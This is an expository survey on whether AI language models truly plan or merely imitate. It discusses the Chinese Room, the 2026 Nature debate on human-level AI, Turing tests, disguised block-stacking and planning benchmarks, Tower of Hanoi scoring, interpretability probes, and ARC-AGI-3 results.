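Searle came to link meaning with consciousness. In 2010 he said the Chinese Room shows that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone could hold that a program might understand Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

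The encyclopedia gives an example in which you ask a woman for the sum of 5 and 7 and she answers 12, but her conscious experience was of hearing you ask for the sum of 10 and 14. If this could happen, her experience would not have produced the right answer. In blindsight, a real condition, people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often point to objects there when pressed to guess. Information can apparently guide some actions without any experience that the person can report. Neither case shows that experience is useless, but we cannot tell whether a system has experience just from its success in reaching goals.

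Rapaport makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI will fall short of complete success only if some essential aspect of cognition turns out not to be computable, and he treats conscious experience as a possible exception to this test.

Experience is more relevant to whether something has a stake in a goal. If a bacterium feels nothing, starvation is bad for it only in the way drought is bad for a lawn. Enactivists may think this is enough to make a goal the bacterium's own. Others would say that nothing matters to a creature unless it can suffer or feel pleasure. On that view, we can't know whether a machine has a stake in anything until we know whether it is conscious.

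## Testing AI systems for planning and for imitation

Researchers can test whether a machine plans and whether it still succeeds when a problem looks unfamiliar, but they have no agreed test for whether it has experiences. Many of the tests they do have bear on an argument that began in *Nature* in February 2026, when Chen and his co-authors claimed that language models already have human-level intelligence.

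### The dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks want to judge machines the way people judge each other. We infer that a colleague understands her work from what she says and which problems she can solve, without looking inside her head. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they accept that no single test is definitive, but say that evidence accumulates. Their argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation. If a system does well on many different tasks, general intelligence is probably the reason.

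They sort the evidence into tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They think current models have reached the expert tier, and that it would be unfair to demand more, since few people make revolutionary discoveries.

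Turing tests on language models show that conversation is weak evidence. In an early experiment by the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones, GPT-3.5 passed for human in 14 percent of games, while ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, passed in 27 percent. Communications of the ACM reports that real people passed in only 63 percent, because players expected the models to sound human. In March 2025, Jones and a colleague reported a test closer to Turing's, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, but only 36 percent of the time without those instructions. Turing's game tests the ability to play a part, which is only one ability among many.

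Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that Chen and his co-authors had confused performance on tasks with intelligence. In a longer version, which Marcus published as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that very different processes can produce the same outputs. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. The critics add that developers often train models on the tests themselves or on similar material.

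Their best example is judging the reliability of news sources. Models and people often gave a source the same rating, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while models tended to stay confident. This difference in process matters in practice because someone who knows she may be wrong can check before she acts.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a language model as taking a random walk from word to word, in which a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops. It argues that making a model larger makes its answers more fluent without changing the underlying process. The description is accurate as far as it goes, but it could also fit a system that plans. Legg and Hutter define every agent as a rule for assigning probabilities to its next action,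 and a system could arrive at those probabilities by looking ahead.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. He says we don't fully understand how people think and can explain their behaviour only by intelligence. But we know that language models work by predicting text, and he thinks this explains their behaviour well enough. To show that a model is intelligent, he argues, we would need evidence that text prediction can't fully explain what it does.

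No computer program could meet this standard, since its instructions and inputs always account for its output. People would fail it too if neuroscience were ever complete. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests, because "it predicts text" is true both of models that can solve a given problem and of models that can't. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes a network's training objective from the behaviour of the finished product, since knowing the objective doesn't tell us how the product will behave.

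In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better reason for treating people and machines differently. An inference to the best explanation must take account of everything we know. We can normally tell at a glance that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, a student who does well in a law exam without her phone has probably understood some law. She is unlikely to have memorised the answers to every past paper, whereas a language model might have.

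Salvaggio (2026) says in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. Whether it is depends on the test. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry forty tonnes can fairly test it with that load, because carrying the load is its purpose. But passing an exam is only a sign of the ability we care about, and a system trained for the exam can pass without having that ability.

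*Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the question in *Nature* is flawed. Human-level intelligence is a set of interrelated abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, it makes sense to test the abilities separately, and planning is a good one to start with because a computer can check every plan.

### What each side should expect

A planning problem has a structure, such as which blocks are on which and what each action does. It also has a surface, the words that describe that structure. A tester can change either one without changing the other, and a system that plans should then respond differently from one that imitates.

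| Change to the problem | A system that uses the structure | A system that relies on familiar wording |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same structure | still succeeds | often fails |
| Familiar words, new structure | changes its answer | repeats the old answer |
| Necessary information removed | fails | may still succeed |

GPT-3.5's mistakes about the transparent bag of popcorn fit the second row. Marcus and his co-authors mention medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, and these fit the third row.

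If planning systems and imitating systems both solve 90 percent of ordinary problems, a right answer to an ordinary problem is no evidence of which kind a system is. If planning systems solve 80 percent of disguised problems and imitating systems solve only 10 percent, one right answer to a disguised problem multiplies the odds that the system is planning rather than imitating by eight. Behavioural tests can be used in this way to answer Maudlin's point about fake fruit.

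If Chen and his co-authors are right, rewording problems should reduce AI systems' success about as much as it reduces people's. Marcus and his co-authors should expect a sharp drop, and if Quattrociocchi is right about size, the drop should be no smaller in larger models. Vannacci's letter makes no prediction, since the known mechanism would explain either result. A moderate drop would be hard to interpret, because people also do much worse on Wason's puzzle when the rule is about letters and numbers.

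### Blocks in disguise

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues began testing language models on small block-stacking problems in 2022. They also wrote a version with misleading names, in which picking up a block became "attack" and stacking it became "overcome". Only the names changed, so an ordinary planning program would find the same plans.

GPT-4 solved about 34 percent of 600 ordinary problems, and no model of that generation solved even 5 percent of the disguised ones. Of 50 people who were each given an ordinary problem, 39 solved it. These results fitted the theory that models were imitating plans they had read. In September 2024, the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 percent of a set of ordinary problems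 that needed at least 20 steps.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, disguised 40 problems in stages by replacing ordinary names with meaningless ones. The model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 problems with ordinary names, 25 when a quarter of the names were meaningless, 19 when half were, 15 when three-quarters were, and 16 when all were. It never refused to try, but it produced more actions that broke the rules or were badly written. The shortest plans were identical at every stage, so the words must have made the difference. Because the sample is small and the model dates from 2024, the results are better evidence of how disguises cause failure than of what the best systems can do.

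### Harder problems and newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they later extended to models from 2026. They wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including delivering packages, running a lift and pushing boxes round a warehouse. Block problems had up to 477 blocks. The models had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names.

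| System | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 100% |

The 11-task gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on ordinary tasks is too small to show which is better. The change across models matters more. The critics' prediction was right about GPT-4.1, which failed completely once the familiar words were removed, but badly wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

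Recognising the domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success on the disguised tasks. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning it wrote before answering and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including the blocks, from their structure, and never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score much more in the domains it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 141 to 134 in the domains it didn't recognise and from 104 to 97 in those it did.

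Gemini's success with large numbers of blocks is less impressive than it looks, because it often unstacked everything and built from the bottom up, which needs hardly any search. In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 ordinary Sokoban tasks and 14 of the disguised ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini therefore seems weaker where mistakes are permanent, although disguising the tasks again made little difference.

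McCarthy's complaint about chess programs applies here too. The conventional planners ran on a single processor with eight gigabytes of memory and a 30-minute limit, and they solved many tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory to run. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the tasks were disguised, so it kept most of its success partly by using more computation.

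### Apple and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a study that many readers took as proof that reasoning models can't reason. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well with a few discs but never succeeded with ten or more. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Giving them the standard algorithm for the puzzle hardly helped.

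The scoring makes this look more like a sudden collapse than it may have been. The shortest solution with $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, and one wrong move anywhere counted as complete failure. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of success is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

If a model gets each move right with independent probability $p = 0.999$, its chance of completing the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution without an error is 88 percent for seven discs, 36 percent for ten and less than 2 percent for twelve. The success rate can therefore fall steeply as discs are added, even if the model understands the puzzle perfectly and slips only once in every thousand moves on average.

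Alex Lawsen and others pointed out further problems. Writing out every move for large puzzles could exceed the permitted length of an answer. Several models could write a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Another of Apple's puzzles, a river crossing, has no solution when there are six or more pairs of travellers and the boat holds three, but models still scored zero for not solving those versions.

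Not every failure was due to the scoring. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 and let a model solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages. It still had difficulty at around eight discs. But when they tested it only on river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, it solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

The Tower of Hanoi mainly tests whether a system can carry out a known recipe without mistakes, since anyone who knows the recipe doesn't need to find a plan. It is still a fair test of reliability, which matters a great deal for reaching goals. But length alone no longer always prevents a system from producing a valid plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps in the lift domain.

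### Plans inside networks

A correct written plan doesn't show when the system chose its steps. The system might have settled on a goal and then worked out the steps to reach it, or it might have produced each step because it fit the previous ones. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers look for a representation of the plan inside the network before the system acts on it.

A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to read information from the activity of a network's units. If a probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

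In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Units that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line leading up to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. Across 25 poems, lines ended in the inserted word about 70 percent of the time.

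The interventions show that the word chosen in advance helped determine the words leading up to it. The active units alone would not have shown this, because they might have been a side effect. This is planning in a modest sense, since the model selects a goal and then finds a way to reach it, even though it produces one word at a time. Describing its output as a random walk therefore leaves out something important. But the plan covers a single line of verse, and the researchers found such advance choices in only about half of the poems they looked at, so the result doesn't show that the same model could plan a journey.

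A much smaller network that plays Sokoban provides a better match for the definition of a plan. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied this network, which had learned the game from rewards alone, without being programmed to search or given a model of how boxes move. For each square of the warehouse, they could use probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these readings mapped the route the network was going to take.

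As the network computed, it updated the map by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and by dropping routes that turned out to be blocked. The map became more accurate if the network had extra time before its first move. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the network usually followed it. The network therefore represents future actions, revises them in light of their likely results and uses them to decide what to do. It can plan only in Sokoban, so it is not at all general.

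These experiments are evidence against the claim that a network trained on rewards or on text can't plan. They don't show how often large language models plan in this way, or whether Gemini used anything similar in the disguised tasks. Gemini's written reasoning is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a model's description of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

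### Right answers without the right model

Other research from 2025 supports the critics. Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied what they called "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had got right. In one case, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

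Such failures were common. When models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, they scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means chance performance. Since these were yes-or-no questions, they answered wrongly a little more than a quarter of the time. They also failed in about 40 percent of their attempts to produce an example.

Mancoridis and her colleagues conclude that a test designed for people can mislead us about a machine. Examiners can rely on a few good questions because people tend to misunderstand a concept in familiar ways, which those questions expose. A machine that misunderstands it in some other way might pass. This is a strong objection to treating exam results as equally good evidence for people and machines. It is weaker evidence that the models understand nothing, because people also have trouble applying concepts they can define. Many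 students can explain why they shouldn't keep paying for a failing project but still do it. To know whether the models' failures are unusual, we would need to know how often people make the same mistakes.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts a system well must have discovered how the system works. In 2025 they trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, but its predictions fitted a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems.

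This establishes that excellent prediction doesn't require the deeper model we might expect. A system can lack that model and still have some knowledge, as Kepler could predict orbits before anyone knew Newton's law. The network was also much narrower than a language model, so we can't infer from it what language models know about physics.

An earlier study by Vafa and colleagues tests more directly whether a system can reach a goal despite obstacles. In 2024 they trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The best network could give valid directions between almost any two places, but the street map implied by its directions contained impossible roads, some of which ran over others. When the researchers closed one percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. The network was therefore more like James's iron filings than his Romeo, because it often failed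 to find a way around an obstacle.

The taxi network also fails by the standard that Chen and his co-authors set. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they say having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A closed street is a simple case of different circumstances. Their standard is sensible, but applying it requires closing the street as well as asking the system to describe what would happen.

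### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released a test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Unlike the block problems and taxi routes, it has no stated goal. Its 135 hand-made games come without instructions, so a player must explore, work out how the game responds, discover what counts as winning and then plan how to win. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The test follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills.

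Language models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first, with a best score of about 0.5 percent in March 2026. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so 0.5 percent doesn't mean one game won in two hundred. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and the accompanying reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

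The models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth step how to turn a container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern on the screen. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The same mistake hindered it on the second level, and it never recovered.

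That last case illustrates the difference between success and ability. For one level, a false theory and a true one produced the same result, but their results differed once the conditions changed. The evidence about why the models failed is less certain than the scores, because ARC Prize used AI tools to find the patterns before a person checked them, and had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get a description of its reasoning.

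Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every model. Within six months, the March scores no longer supported the claim that language models can't deal with unfamiliar problems.

This rise is good evidence of a new ability, but how general the ability is remains less clear. The official scores come from games that developers can't see, but developers could train a model on thousands of games similar to the public ones. The model would then be skilled at exploring small puzzle games with simple graphics, and Chollet would give it much less credit for learning each new one. A test with a different interface and different kinds of goals would help show how much of the improvement carries over.

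### The model or the system?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent on the same test with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the material available to the model while it works. The Next Web headlined its report "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The headline is only partly right, because the model had already overcome most of the games' difficulty with the standard harness.

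In a more extreme case, published in November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without a mistake. On each call, the model had to supply only the next move, following a strategy that the researchers had written into the instructions. The system called the model several times for each move, until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. The same model would have had almost no chance of writing out the whole solution by itself.

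The goal-based definition applies to whatever reaches the goal, which in these cases is the whole system. Lin points out that such a system can act as a controller in a closed loop, where the results of one action become part of the next input, although each call to the model still only predicts text. The loop seems relevant even though the network itself lacks it, just as we say that a person did long division even when a pencil helped.

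But it matters which part of the system supplies which ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers supplied the strategy, the voting supplied most of the reliability, and the model only had to apply a rule to one position at a time. The result shows that the system was well organised, but it is very little evidence that the model can plan. In ARC-AGI-3, if the harness only keeps the model's own discoveries available to it, it helps as a notebook helps a person, and the model deserves credit for working out the rules. If the harness contained hints about the games, some of the credit would belong to the engineers.

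Researchers can find out whether a success depends on the model or the harness by changing one and keeping the other. If a weaker model fails with the same harness, the harness alone isn't enough to explain the success. If the stronger model succeeds with several different harnesses, its success doesn't depend on any one of them. Turing test results also depend on the setup, since GPT-4.5 did twice as well when it was given a persona. Similar instructions would not by themselves make GPT-4.1 solve disguised planning tasks. OpenAI could test its Navier–Stokes result in the same way by giving one agent as much computing time as the 10,000 agents had in total, and then by running the same arrangement of 10,000 agents with an older model.
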